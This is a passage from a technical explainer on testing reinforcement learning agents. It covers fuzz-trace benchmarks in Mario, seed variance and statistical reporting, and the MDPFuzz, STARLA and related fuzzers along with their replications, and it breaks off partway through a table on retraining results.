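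A tester therefore needs another score to compare with the agent's. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* derives one from the reference trace, the sequence of actions that completed the level during the search for boundary states. A genetic algorithm turns that sequence into a varied set of new ones, called fuzz traces, and the tester checks whether the agent's score is higher than theirs.

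### Breeding action sequences

A genetic algorithm scores the fitness of every candidate in a population, then makes the next generation by altering and combining candidates, with fitter ones more likely to be chosen. Here the candidates are lists of actions, and the first population contains only the reference trace.

Crossover cuts two parent lists at the same position and joins the start of one to the end of the other. In Mario, the second part may then begin in the wrong place, so a jump that used to clear a pit comes too early. Tappler and colleagues used crossover for only a quarter of new lists and mutation for the rest. Mutation edits a list one or more times, and each edit inserts, removes, changes or appends between 1 and 15 actions, with the number chosen at random. Mutation stops with probability 0.2 after each edit, so a list goes through five edits on average, each involving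 an average of eight actions.

The fitness of a list is

F = 2c + 1.5r₊ + (1 − |r₋|)

where c measures how many new states the list reaches, and r₊ and r₋ are its positive and negative rewards. The algorithm scales each term by the largest value in the current generation. For c, it counts the states that the list visits and no earlier generation had visited.

The paper describes a list's score in words as the number of new states it visits, which fits the aim of exploring the level. The printed formula subtracts the two sets of states the other way round, so it counts the old states that the new list misses. Suppose earlier generations had visited 1,000 states. A list that killed Mario after five of those states would score 0 by the description but 995 by the formula. A list that visited 150 of them and 50 new ones would score 50 by the description and 850 by the formula.

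Because novelty has the largest weight, the fittest list doesn't have to complete the level. Suppose one list completes it with a fifth as many new states as the list that reaches the most, all the available reward (r₊ = 1) and half the largest penalty. Its fitness is 0.4 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.4. If the list that reaches the most new states ends in death, with 60% of the reward and the largest penalty, its fitness is higher, at 2 + 0.9 + 0 = 2.9.

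The algorithm ran for 50 generations of 50 lists and kept the fittest list of each generation. This took a few hours on a laptop, while training the agents had taken several days on a computing cluster.

### Taking over in the middle of a level

Tests that all begin at the start of the level don't show how the agent performs from other states. In what Tappler and colleagues call robust performance testing, the tester therefore plays the first 20 actions of a fuzz trace and then lets the agent finish the episode. For comparison, the tester also plays the rest of the fuzz trace from the same state. The tester runs each continuation ten times for each of ten randomly chosen traces, then repeats this with the first 40 actions, the first 60 and so on, until fewer than ten traces are long enough.

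For example, suppose the first 100 actions of a trace earn 250 points. Over ten runs, the rest of the trace earns another 500 points eight times and only 100 the two times Mario dies early, for an average of 420. Starting from the same point, the agent plays faster and earns 560 points in each of the six runs it finishes, but only 60 in each of the other four, for an average of 360. Adding the first 250 points to both gives the trace 670 and the agent 610.

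The shared points make the gap of 60 look smaller without changing it. The agent's total is 91% of the trace's, but the agent earned only 86% as many points as the trace after taking over. When the agent takes over later, a larger share of both totals comes from the shared part and fewer dangers remain, so scores that converge near the end of the level don't show that the agent plays the ending well.

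Tappler and colleagues tested agents after 20,000 and 80,000 training episodes. From early starting points, only the two-action agent trained for 80,000 episodes outperformed the fuzz traces. No agent came close to matching the traces after 20,000 episodes, and the agent that could also run left barely improved with more training. They suggest that a larger action set may make an agent less robust, and note that an agent that can turn back has many more states to learn about. However, they bred separate fuzz traces for each action set, so agents with different action sets also had different benchmarks and starting states. This may account for some of the difference between agents.

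The agents trained with sparse rewards did worse than their fuzz traces unless they took over after more than 280 actions, near the end of the level. On the second level, the agents trained with the normal reward also matched the fuzz traces only when they took over very late, after the traces had already brought Mario past several dangers.

### What a fixed list of actions can show

A fuzz trace can't react to chance events, which can make a sensible plan look poor.

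When it doesn't slip, the cautious lava robot crosses from E3 with the actions "up, right, right, right". If it follows these four actions as a fixed list, regardless of slips, it reaches the goal in 54% of attempts, enters the lava in 6%, and ends on some other tile in 40%. The cautious policy always reaches the goal because it corrects for each slip.

With a reward of +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling into lava and no discounting, the fixed list of actions has an average return of 0.47. The direct policy averages 0.49, even though it falls into the lava in a quarter of its crossings. An agent that beats a fuzz trace may do so only because it can react to random events, which a fixed trace cannot.

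Losing to a fixed list of actions is stronger evidence about an agent than beating one. If the best policy can see the full state, it does at least as well as any fixed list, so an agent that earns less than the list falls short of the best policy by at least the difference. Suppose the fuzzer finds a long list that alternates "up" and "right", which ends in the lava only about 3% of the time and has an average return of about 0.94. The direct policy's average return is 0.45 lower, and a better policy could avoid that whole shortfall. Whether the direct policy beats its benchmark therefore depends on how good a list the fuzzer happens to find.

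The argument is weaker for an agent that sees only part of the state. If two places in a level look the same on the screen but need different actions, a list can get both right because it sets the action for each step in advance. No policy that acts on the current images alone can do that. Losing to the list would then show that better play is possible, but perhaps only for an agent with memory.

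The comparison also needs enough runs. Each prefix length gives 100 agent episodes, but they come from only ten starting states, so one very hard start can pull down the average. Tappler and colleagues rerun the fuzz traces after selecting them, so a trace that looked good during fuzzing because of a lucky run gets no lasting advantage.

### Reward as a guide to safety

An agent must survive long enough in Mario to earn a lot of reward, so a tester might use reward to estimate safety. Tappler and colleagues compared mean reward with the frequency of fails for all their agents, at four stages of training and on all the safety suites, and found a correlation of −0.7. A correlation of −1 would mean that fails decrease in a straight line as reward increases.

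Part of this correlation comes from the game's reward scheme. When Mario dies, he receives a penalty and earns nothing more in the level, so each death raises the fail frequency and lowers the reward. Agents early in training also tend to die often and score poorly. Combining results from several stages of training can therefore produce a strong correlation even if reward is a poor guide to which of two well-trained agents is safer.

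Even taken at face value, a correlation of −0.7 leaves many exceptions. Its square is 0.49, so a linear fit explains only about half of the variance in fail frequency. If both measures followed a normal distribution, the agent with the higher reward would be less safe in about a quarter of all pairs. The safest agent earned the least reward on the simple suite among those trained for 20,000 episodes, but the most among those trained for 80,000.

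The correlation also depends on the reward function. Changing the penalty for lava reversed the order of the lava robots' returns, even though both policies stayed the same. A tester who wants to know how often an agent fails should count the failures, which takes no extra runs.

### Each training run is one observation

On the second Mario level, the two-action agent performed better after 40,000 training episodes than after 80,000. The experiment had only one agent per combination of settings, and another training seed might have reversed the order, so this result doesn't show that longer training is harmful in general.

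To compare training methods, a tester has to train several agents with each. If N training runs produce N policies and each plays m independent episodes, the variance of their average score is

σ_b²/N + σ_w²/(N·m)

where σ_b² is the variance between the policies' true scores and σ_w² is the average variance between episodes of one policy. Playing more episodes shrinks only the second term.

The method described earlier produces the cautious robot in 70% of training runs and the direct robot in the rest, and its average failure rate from E3 is 7.6%. If a tester trains five policies and runs 100 episodes with each, the standard error of the estimated average is 5.3 percentage points. Running 10,000 episodes with each policy only reduces it to 5.2 points. Training 50 policies and running ten episodes with each reduces it to 2.0 points, with the same total of 500 episodes as in the first case.

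*GzDRL* (2026), a paper on training agents in the robot simulator Gazebo, isolates the effect of the training seed. On a hovering task, the learning curves from five training runs with the same seed looked identical, while the curves from five runs with different seeds varied widely. All the policies ran on the same 20 test episodes, so the variation came from training.

Fixing the seed doesn't always make training repeatable. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained two sets of 100 agents with the same seeds and found little correlation between the two sets of scores, because calculations on graphics processors can vary slightly from run to run. Even when training is repeatable, rerunning it with the same seed only reproduces one observation.

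Some papers still calculate their uncertainty from episodes. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) uses eight training seeds and 100 test episodes for each policy, and acknowledges that its intervals describe variation between episodes, not seeds. Such an interval can be very narrow and still not indicate how a ninth training run would turn out. Conversely, *Let's Play Again* (2019), a study of Atari agents, points out that researchers who train with several seeds may still neglect how much each finished agent's scores vary.

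### Ten runs that looked like two methods

Henderson and colleagues showed that results from a few training runs can be misleading. They used the TRPO algorithm to train ten agents to make a simulated cheetah run, with identical settings but different random seeds. They then split the agents into two groups of five and averaged each group's learning curves. The two averages looked like results from different algorithms, and a t-test gave a p-value of 0.0016.

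That p-value shouldn't be taken literally. Ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways, so a random split would produce even the most lopsided division about 0.8% of the time. The test also averaged over the whole of training, and neighbouring points on one learning curve aren't independent. The experiment shows that such a split can happen, but it doesn't measure how often. Still, according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), all the deep reinforcement learning papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

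The difference between two implementations of the same algorithm can be even larger. Henderson and colleagues ran three implementations of TRPO on the cheetah task with the same default network. The implementations' average returns over five runs were 1,939, 834 and 205. Someone who compared a new method with the weakest implementation could report a large improvement that came entirely from the choice of code.

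Some apparent differences between algorithms became doubtful when Henderson and colleagues calculated confidence intervals. On a walking task, one algorithm scored 44% more than another on average, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −81% to 112%, so the data were consistent with either a large improvement or a large loss.

The average performance across training runs may also be unlike the result of any individual run. For *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) ran each of two training algorithms, PPO and SAC, 100 times on each of 59 control tasks. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, about 30% of the PPO runs failed. A researcher who trained only five PPO agents on that task would have a 17% chance of seeing no failures.

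Suppose 30 of 100 runs fail and score 0, while the other 70 score 800. The mean is 560, with a 95% interval of about 488 to 632, but no run scores near that range. The interval correctly describes the uncertainty in the mean and would narrow with more runs, but a reader could easily mistake it for the range of results to expect. The standard deviation is 367, so even a range of one standard deviation around the mean goes down only to 193 and excludes every failed run.

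Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the gap between the 5th- and 95th-percentile runs as a share of the possible score range. They calculated this from the last 100,000 training steps and averaged it over 21 tasks that all their algorithms could learn to some extent. The gap was 33% for PPO, 25% for SAC and 11% for TD-MPC, which learns a model of the environment. In their experiments with image classifiers, it never exceeded 5%. Although TD-MPC had the smallest gap of the three, on 17 of 48 tasks even its 95th-percentile run earned less than 200 of the possible 1,000 points. The gap is useful only together with the scores, because it can also be small when all the runs do badly.

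### Summarising many runs and tasks

Most benchmarks contain several tasks, and researchers usually combine the scores into one number. For Atari games, they first rescale the scores so that random play gets 0 and an average human player gets 1. The invented scores below are for two methods, each with four training runs per game.

| | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| Method X | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 3.5 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 |
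| Method Y | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 |

X has a higher mean than Y (0.875 versus 0.65) only because of one run. Agarwal and colleagues recommend four ways to look at such results.

The interquartile mean discards the lowest and highest quarters of all the scores and averages the rest. For X, this leaves 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, with a mean of 0.55. For Y, it leaves 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, with a mean of 0.65, so Y is now ahead.

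A bootstrap interval estimates how much a summary would change if someone repeated the training. For each game, a computer draws four scores at random from the four that a method achieved, allowing repeats. It then recalculates the summary and repeats the whole procedure thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. For the mean, this gives about 0.4 to 1.7 for X and 0.57 to 0.73 for Y. The interval for X is wide because the score of 3.5 is missing from 32% of the draws and appears two or more times in 26%.

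A performance profile shows the fraction of runs that score above each threshold. At a threshold of 0.55, the fraction is 50% for method X and 75% for method Y. At a threshold of 1, it is 12.5% for X and zero for Y. The curves therefore cross, so the better method depends on whether the user needs reliable moderate scores or an occasional very high one.

The probability of improvement is the chance that a random run of one method beats a random run of the other on a randomly chosen task. Each game has 16 possible pairs of runs, and a tie counts as half a win. Y wins 11.5 of the 16 pairs in both Game A and Game B, so its probability of improvement over X is 72%. This figure ignores the size of each win, so replacing the score of 3.5 with 0.8 would not change it.

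Agarwal and colleagues applied these tools to Atari 100k, a benchmark in which agents learn each of 26 games from two to three hours of play. They trained each of five published algorithms 100 times on every game, then drew smaller sets of these runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. Most earlier papers had compared medians over the games using three or five runs, but a reliable comparison of medians would need 50 to 100. The algorithm DER may be better than OTR, although the published medians had suggested the opposite.

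Different scoring rules caused further errors. The paper on the CURL algorithm reported the best of ten evaluations made during training, while papers on rival algorithms reported final scores. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way as CURL, its score was far above CURL's published result. Someone who intends to train several agents and keep the best can test that procedure, but each complete round of training and selection then counts as one observation.

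The interquartile mean needs fewer runs than the median to detect the same improvement, but it can hide the worst runs, which is a serious drawback for safety. If two of ten training runs produce the direct robot and the other eight produce the cautious one, the interquartile mean of their success rates is 100%, because it leaves out the rates of both direct robots. A performance profile would still show those rates at its lower end.

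Agarwal and colleagues also reanalysed results from Procgen, a set of 16 games that tests whether agents can handle new levels. Several published improvements had a probability of improvement of only 50% to 70%. One algorithm had only a 40% to 50% chance of beating another that it was supposed to improve on. The probability of improvement measures how often one method beats another, not how likely the improvement is to be real. With enough runs, a researcher can be almost certain that one method wins about 60% of the time.

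Bootstrap intervals can fail when there are too few runs to draw from. Agarwal and colleagues found that ten runs per game were enough for their combined Atari scores, where each draw uses 260 results, but that 30 were often too few for the mean of a single game. *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024) calls for at least 100 seeds per algorithm and environment, based on other ways of combining scores. In the invented example, four runs per game are clearly too few. The score of 3.5 appears at least three times in 5% of the draws, and the interquartile mean can't discard all the copies, so its 95% interval for X extends above 1.

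### Practice in 2025 and 2026

The way papers report results has changed more clearly than the number of runs they use. Tanaka and Mahmood describe the bootstrap interval for the interquartile mean as one of the most popular measures of uncertainty, so the advice from 2021 has had some effect. But they find that many studies combine several tasks and neglect the variation between runs on each task. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) studied papers from five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. Documentation of experiments improved over that period, but the improvement began before the conferences introduced reproducibility checklists, and the checklists didn't speed it up overall. These results cover AI research in general, so reinforcement learning may differ.

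Computing costs still limit the number of seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026) discusses post-training, in which reinforcement learning refines an already trained model. It measured a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between seeds. With that much variation, detecting a 5-point gain takes about 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain about 44, and a 2-point gain about 99. According to the paper, almost nobody runs a hundred seeds, and most of its own 2-point gains had been indefensible too.

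*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) withdraws an earlier draft's claim that one failed training run showed a limit of the method. That run had succeeded in none of 14 test cases. Repeating the same training with five seeds gave success rates from 0 to 86%, with an average well above the untrained agent's.

Other recent papers use more runs. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trains with 20 seeds on eight environments. With three seeds, the order of the methods was unclear. The 95% interval was about ±40% of the mean with three seeds and ±22% with five. *CRAX* concludes that seeds beyond the fifth add little on most tasks, but ±22% is still too wide to separate two methods that differ by 10%. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses 50 seeds, compares its methods seed by seed and calculates its intervals over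 training runs. Even when all 50 runs learned the task, the interval for the chance that a new run would learn it was 92.9% to 100%. These papers show that careful comparisons are feasible on small tasks, but not how common they are across the field.

More training runs can't make up for too few test situations. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares agents with and without memory in small grid worlds and separates the effects of training seeds, test maps and repeated evaluations. Evaluating each agent three more times reduced the number of seeds needed for one comparison only from 43 to 36. Twenty-one seeds were enough to measure the difference between two kinds of agent to within 5 percentage points on the 64 maps tested. Estimating that difference equally precisely for new maps would take 178 seeds, and no number of seeds would be enough to estimate one agent type's success rate that precisely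 without more test maps.

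## Searching automatically for failures

Adding test situations helps only if the policy fails in some of them. The suites built from boundary states start the policy near danger, but only along one route, whereas fuzzers can search the whole range of starting situations. Several fuzzers exist, and later tests by other researchers have contradicted some of the designers' claims.

### How MDPFuzz picks its next test

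*MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) describes a fuzzer that needs neither the policy's network nor the environment's transition probabilities. The tester must only be able to set the starting state, record the states that follow and add up the reward. The fuzzer changes nothing after the start. If it rearranged the traffic halfway through a drive, cars would jump to new positions, and a crash in such a drive might never happen on a real road.

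A run fails only if it ends in something concrete, such as a collision, no matter how strange the decisions along the way. To see how much strange decisions matter, Pang and colleagues ran 1,000 drives of 100 frames each in the CARLA simulator and forced the steering fully left or right in randomly chosen frames. No car crashed when they did this in one frame per drive, and only 11.5% of drives ended in a crash when they did it in half the frames.

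The fuzzer keeps a pool of starting states and fills it with random ones at first. For each state s, it measures how much the total reward r changes when the start shifts by a small random amount Δ:

sensitivity(s) = |r(s) − r(s + Δ)| / ‖Δ‖

Suppose moving another car by one metre changes the reward by 20 points in one drive and by 2 points in another. The first drive's starting state is then ten times as sensitive, and the fuzzer selects it ten times as often. The search then repeats these steps until time runs out:

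1. Select a state from the pool with probability proportional to its sensitivity.
2. Change it slightly at random and check that the result is still a valid start.
3. Run the policy from the new state.
4. If the run fails, record the new state as a failure.
5. If it passes, add the new state to the pool if it earned less reward than the state it came from, or if the sequence of states in the run looks new.

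The reward rule lets small changes accumulate. The search may move from a start where the policy earns 80 points to one where it earns 70, then 50, and then to one that ends in a crash, even though no single small change to the original start would have caused that crash.

To decide whether a run looks new, MDPFuzz estimates how densely earlier runs cover the same sequence of states. For a run of M states, the density is

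p = p(s₀) · ∏ p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ), with t running from 0 to M − 2

Each fraction is the density of the next state given the current one. The formula can leave out earlier states because of the Markov property. The densities come from two Gaussian mixture models, which are weighted sums of bell curves. One models single states and the other models pairs of successive states. If p is below a threshold τ, the fuzzer counts the run as new and updates both models so that similar runs will get higher densities. In an example from Pang and colleagues, a run with a density of 0.008 falls below a threshold of 0.01, and the update raises its density to 0.048.

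Comparing a new run with 3,000 stored runs one by one took 157 seconds, while the method's mixture models took a quarter of a second, regardless of how many runs came before.

However, p is a density rather than a probability, so it can exceed 1, and its size depends on the units. With 100 factors, p is about 10^−30 if each is 0.5 and about 10^30 if each is 2. Measuring one distance in centimetres instead of metres divides every factor by 100. A threshold τ of 0.01 may therefore separate long runs by their scale more than by their novelty. Mazouni and Gotlieb, who replicated the work, found that most values were close to either zero or infinity, and that raising τ from 0.01 to 1 made little difference.

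Pang and colleagues tried the fuzzer on five systems, not all of them trained by reinforcement learning. One, a set of networks for aircraft collision avoidance, was trained on labelled examples. In 12 hours, the fuzzer found an average of between 81 and 162 failures, depending on the system. Failures were much harder to find in some systems than in others. The fuzzer tried about 21 changed starts for each collision by a driving policy trained with reinforcement learning. In Coop Navi, a game in which three agents must reach landmarks without bumping into each other, it tried about 6,600 per collision.

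They also reported that the fuzzer found far fewer failures when they switched off the novelty check. The replication overturned this result, which was their main evidence that the density calculation helped.

### What the replication found

Mazouni and Gotlieb began with the original code and found several errors in it. In Coop Navi, the program stored references to the simulator's states instead of copies, so each stored "start" changed during the run and the pool filled with final states. The program also calculated a shifted start for the sensitivity measure but never used it. In BipedalWalker, about one mutation in five left the start unchanged.

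Most of the code for the comparison was missing too. The version without the novelty check existed only for BipedalWalker, and it still calculated every density but did not use them. In a test with a time limit, these unneeded calculations make the simpler version look worse than it is. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that the original evaluation ran the comparison this way.

After the errors were fixed and both versions were given the same amount of time, the version without the novelty check found more failures in three of the four environments, all except CARLA. In Coop Navi, the original result reappeared only when the errors were left in, which suggests that they were already there during the original evaluation.

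Next, they rewrote both versions from the published algorithm and added three environments: Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Taxi, a grid world where the agent picks up a passenger and drops them off. They gave each method 5,000 tests instead of a fixed number of hours, so the novelty check no longer ran fewer tests because of its slow calculations. They ran each experiment five times, or three times in CARLA.

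The simpler version found at least as many failures in all seven environments, including 175% more on aircraft collision avoidance and 33% more in CARLA. So in some environments, the novelty check steers the search towards less useful starts. One likely reason is that a run can be new without being anywhere near failure, and each harmless new start added to the pool makes the promising ones less likely to be selected. The check also more than doubled the total running time everywhere except CARLA, where the simulator takes most of the time. Mazouni and Gotlieb tried 20 combinations of the other two settings and found none that justified the check.

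The other parts of the method, selecting sensitive starts and keeping those with falling rewards, do seem to help, since both versions beat random testing in six of the seven environments.

In Lunar Lander, all three methods did equally well. The landscape was fixed, so a test case was only the sideways and vertical push the craft gets at the start. Mazouni and Gotlieb tested four million evenly spaced pushes. About 0.5% led to failure, and these were concentrated in certain regions. The fuzzers didn't exploit these regions, though a fuzzer should be able to. At a 0.5% failure rate, 5,000 random tests find about 25 failures, with a standard deviation of 5, so five repeats could easily miss a modest advantage.

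### STARLA's search through whole episodes

STARLA, the data-box tool by Zolfagharian and colleagues, searches for failing episodes rather than failing starts. It first groups states that the agent values alike. Two states s₁ and s₂ belong to the same group if, for every action a,

⌈Q(s₁, a)/d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a)/d⌉

where Q is the agent's estimated return and the brackets mean rounding up. With d = 1, a state with Q-values of 12.3 and 14.8 joins one with 12.9 and 14.1, because both pairs round up to 13 and 15.

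A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, then predicts whether an episode contains a fault from the groups of states that the episode visits. Its accuracy depends heavily on the size of the groups. The Cart Pole data contained about 250,000 distinct states. With d = 0.005, they formed 195,073 groups, and the classifier was right 63% of the time, slightly less often than if it had always predicted "no fault" (about 65%). With d = 1, there were 1,035 groups, and the accuracy was 97%. With d = 100, there were only four groups, and the accuracy fell to 77%.

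A genetic algorithm uses these predictions to create new episodes from existing ones. Crossover splices two episodes at a point where both are in the same group of states. Mutation changes one state and lets the agent continue from there. The algorithm favors episodes with low rewards, high predicted fault probabilities, or small differences between the probabilities of the agent's two most likely actions. It runs the spliced episodes only after the search ends, to save simulation time.

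Zolfagharian and colleagues compared STARLA with random testing on Cart Pole, where a fault occurs when the cart leaves its track, and on a version of Mountain Car where the car mustn't cross the left edge. STARLA needs randomly generated episodes to start from. The researchers considered both the case where the tester already has these episodes and the case where generating them uses part of the budget.

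| | Episodes run | Faults, STARLA | Faults, random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, stock free | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 |
| Cart Pole, stock counted | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 |
| Mountain Car, stock free | 2,948 | 466 | 390 |
| Mountain Car, stock counted | 4,448 | 657 | 591 |

STARLA found between 11% and 32% more faults than random testing. But these agents failed often even under random testing, which found a fault in a third of the Cart Pole episodes and 13% of the Mountain Car episodes. Zolfagharian and colleagues note that the standard rewards do little to discourage these faults, and they expect far fewer in real systems. The results therefore don't show how well STARLA would do when failures are rare.

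The classifier was also less accurate on the episodes that the search produced. In Cart Pole, STARLA proposed an average of 5,313 faulty episodes, but no more than 2,367 of them, or 45%, were faulty when run. In Mountain Car, at most 466 of 2,809 were faulty, or 17%, barely above the rate for random testing. The 97% accuracy was measured on episodes that had really happened, while many of the proposed ones combined two halves that might not fit together.

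If the agent chooses a different action from the recorded one when STARLA replays a proposed episode, STARLA replaces what the agent observes with the recorded state and checks whether the agent then picks the expected action. Zolfagharian and colleagues defend this by noting that the recorded and actual states are usually very similar and that real sensors are noisy. Even so, some of the faults may depend on a slightly wrong observation, which random testing never gives the agent.

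Developers can still learn things from the failures that they can't learn from a count. Decision trees trained on STARLA's episodes produced readable rules. According to one rule, an episode is faulty if the cart nears the right edge with the pole leaning strongly to the right, and was never in a position further back where the agent could still have steadied the pole. The agent then has to push the cart off the track to keep the pole up. Zolfagharian and colleagues concede that random testing may find more faults than STARLA in simple environments with fast simulators, because it can run far more episodes in the same time.

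### Other ways to steer the search

Later tools mostly replace one part of MDPFuzz. CureFuzz trains one network to predict the outputs of another and treats a large error as a sign that a situation is new. A tool that Kang and colleagues call G-Model uses a diffusion model, the kind of network used in many image generators, to produce unusual test situations. QDFuzz uses quality-diversity search, which looks for failure-prone situations that also lead to different kinds of behaviour. SeqDivFuzz stops a run early if it resembles previous ones.

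Lin and colleagues object to relying on reward. In Cart Pole, every successful run earns the same reward, so reward can't be used to tell which of two passing runs came closer to failure. Their method, Prior Random Testing, uses the tester's own idea of what makes the task hard, such as a high starting speed in Cart Pole or more traffic in CARLA. The tester names a difficult value for each number in the starting situation, and the method tests near those values first. It then spreads its tests as evenly as possible by choosing the value farthest from any earlier test. For example, if a number can range from 0 to 1 and the tester has tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the next test is at 1, which is 0.3 from its nearest neighbour, and the one after that is at 0.5. An exact search over several numbers at once would be very slow, so the method chooses them one at a time.

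A setting called λ controls how close each test is to the chosen point. With λ = 1, the method picks a value uniformly from the gap, while with λ = 3, 46% of the values it picks in an interior gap fall within the central tenth. Lin and colleagues report that, on four standard environments, the method needed less than half as many tests as random testing to find a first failure.

The method works best when the tester guesses correctly where the policy will fail. Difficulty isn't always a good guide, because a policy can pass a harder situation and fail an easier one, and the metamorphic tests by Eniser and colleagues depend on such cases. Spreading the tests evenly protects against a wrong guess, but it takes longer to find a small group of failures in an unexpected place. Reward guidance doesn't always fail on Cart Pole, since both of Mazouni and Gotlieb's fuzzers beat random testing there,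 though with a different agent.

### Six methods on the same budget

The designers of most of these tools tested them under different conditions, and many left out random testing. Kang and colleagues ran five fuzzers and random testing for 12 hours each on the same three environments, with five repeats. They used an "updated version" of MDPFuzz, citing the replication as their reason, so they probably left out the novelty check, though they don't say so outright. They counted a crash only if a validation policy completed the same task.

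| Average "unique" crashes | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |

MDPFuzz came first in all three environments, but only on BipedalWalker was its lead large compared with the variation between runs. On MountainCar, it found 2% more crashes than random testing. On CARLA, it found 85% more, but the standard deviation between its five runs was 55% of the mean, or about 160 crashes. Kang and colleagues compared the methods with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on paired runs, which can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.0625 with only five pairs. The CARLA runs alone therefore couldn't have shown a significant difference at the usual 5% level, so the overall ranking, which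 puts MDPFuzz in a group of its own, must draw on more than one environment.

Random testing found more crashes than four of the five fuzzers on both MountainCar and BipedalWalker, mainly because it spends no time choosing tests and so can run more of them. On MountainCar, 1.31% of MDPFuzz's tests led to a crash, compared with 0.91% of the random ones, but random testing ran 40% more tests. On BipedalWalker, QDFuzz had the highest crash rate, at 5.56%, but found fewer crashes than random testing because it ran less than a third as many tests.

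The CARLA simulator is so slow that each method ran only about 2,000 tests. Choosing tests carefully adds little to the running time in that case, and three fuzzers found more crashes on average than random testing. For a tester with a slow simulator, crashes per test are therefore a better guide than the total number of crashes found in a fast one.

Some of the low totals reflect how a tool discards situations. Every fuzzer started with 1,000 situations on BipedalWalker, and CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 crashes in all five repeats, which suggests that it drops each situation after finding one crash from it. Kang and colleagues note that CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz discard situations so aggressively that both ran out well before the 12 hours were over. Running them longer wouldn't have raised their totals, though a different rule for discarding situations might have.

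### Thousands of crashes, a few kinds of failure

Kang and colleagues count two crashes as different if either the starting situation or the path to the crash differs. In a simulator with continuous positions and speeds, almost any change to the start alters the path slightly, so practically every crash counts as unique. The results of the random tests support this, since "unique" crashes occurred in 0.91%, 1.81% and 6.61% of runs in the three environments, close to the policies' ordinary failure rates.

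Counting unique crashes can be misleading, as MountainCar shows. The fuzzers there changed only one number, the car's starting position, so MDPFuzz's 5,861 unique crashes are points on a line. They could all lie in one or two short stretches where the policy makes the same mistake. The definition of uniqueness also favours fuzzers that make small changes, because once they find a start close to a weakness, they can keep producing slightly different crashes from it.

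To measure variety, Kang and colleagues grouped similar crashes. Input diversity is the number of groups among the starting situations, and output diversity is the number among the paths to the crash. In examples from two BipedalWalker groups, the robot fell forwards in one group and backwards in the other.

| Average number of groups | BipedalWalker, input | BipedalWalker, output | CARLA, input | CARLA, output |
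|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |

In CARLA, MDPFuzz found the most crashes but the fewest kinds. Its 291 crashes fell into two groups when grouped by path, while random testing's 157 fell into about six and SeqDivFuzz's 77 into about eight. A developer who wants to know what is wrong with the policy might therefore learn more from SeqDivFuzz's crashes.

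The two scores also measure different things, so varied starting situations don't guarantee varied failures. On BipedalWalker, SeqDivFuzz's crashes covered eight groups of terrain but only two groups of falls, while those from random testing covered two groups of terrain and almost 16 groups of falls.

These scores are rough. The measure that sets the number of groups compares each group with its neighbours, so it needs at least two groups. A score of 2.0 may therefore mean all the crashes were of one kind. On MountainCar, every method scored 2.0 for output. Some CARLA scores also varied by more than half their mean between repeats.

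Kang and colleagues also found that the fuzzers rarely crashed the policy from the same starting situations, and they recommend combining several tools. This may well be good advice, but the lack of overlap is weak evidence for it. When starting situations consist of continuous numbers, even two runs of the same fuzzer would rarely produce identical ones. The overlap between groups of similar crashes would be more informative.

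### Retraining on the failures

Developers can use the failures found in testing as training data. Pang and colleagues did this with the aircraft networks. They labelled 13,600 frames from failing runs by hand, giving each the action that would have avoided the collision, and added an equal number of frames from random runs. After retraining, 12 hours of fuzzing found 29 failures instead of 139, and the average reward on 3,000 ordinary starts hardly changed. Hand-labelling is feasible for a network with five inputs and a handful of possible turns, but few policies are that simple.

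In their 2024 study, Tappler and colleagues, the Graz group behind the Mario tests, reuse their fuzz traces to avoid labelling by hand. When the agent fails a test, they look through the traces for ones that get past the same place safely, and keep the parts close to the failure. If there are too few, they run another search. The agent then trains on these demonstrations of safe behaviour alongside its own experience, and they test it again. If it still fails, they repeat the cycle.

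They tried this on four Mario levels and in difficult grid worlds, and report that it corrected most of the unsafe behaviour they had found. Simply training for longer didn't make the agents safer, so the improvement seems to have come from the demonstrations. But such a result applies only to the places tested, as the repaired agent on the third Mario level showed.

Kang and colleagues tested directly whether repairs carry over. They retrained the BipedalWalker policy separately on the crashes from each of their six methods, then tested every retrained policy with all six. Each training set contained 10,000 steps from crashes and 90,000 from normal runs. Crash steps had ten times the weight, so they made up slightly more than half of what the policy trained on. The table shows how retraining changed the number of crashes found in 12 hours.

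| Retrained on crashes from | Tested with random | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | G-Model | SeqDivFuzz | QDFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8% | −24% | 0% | −8% | +15% | −51% |
| MDPFuzz | −11% | −20% | −1% | −9% | +24% | −59% |
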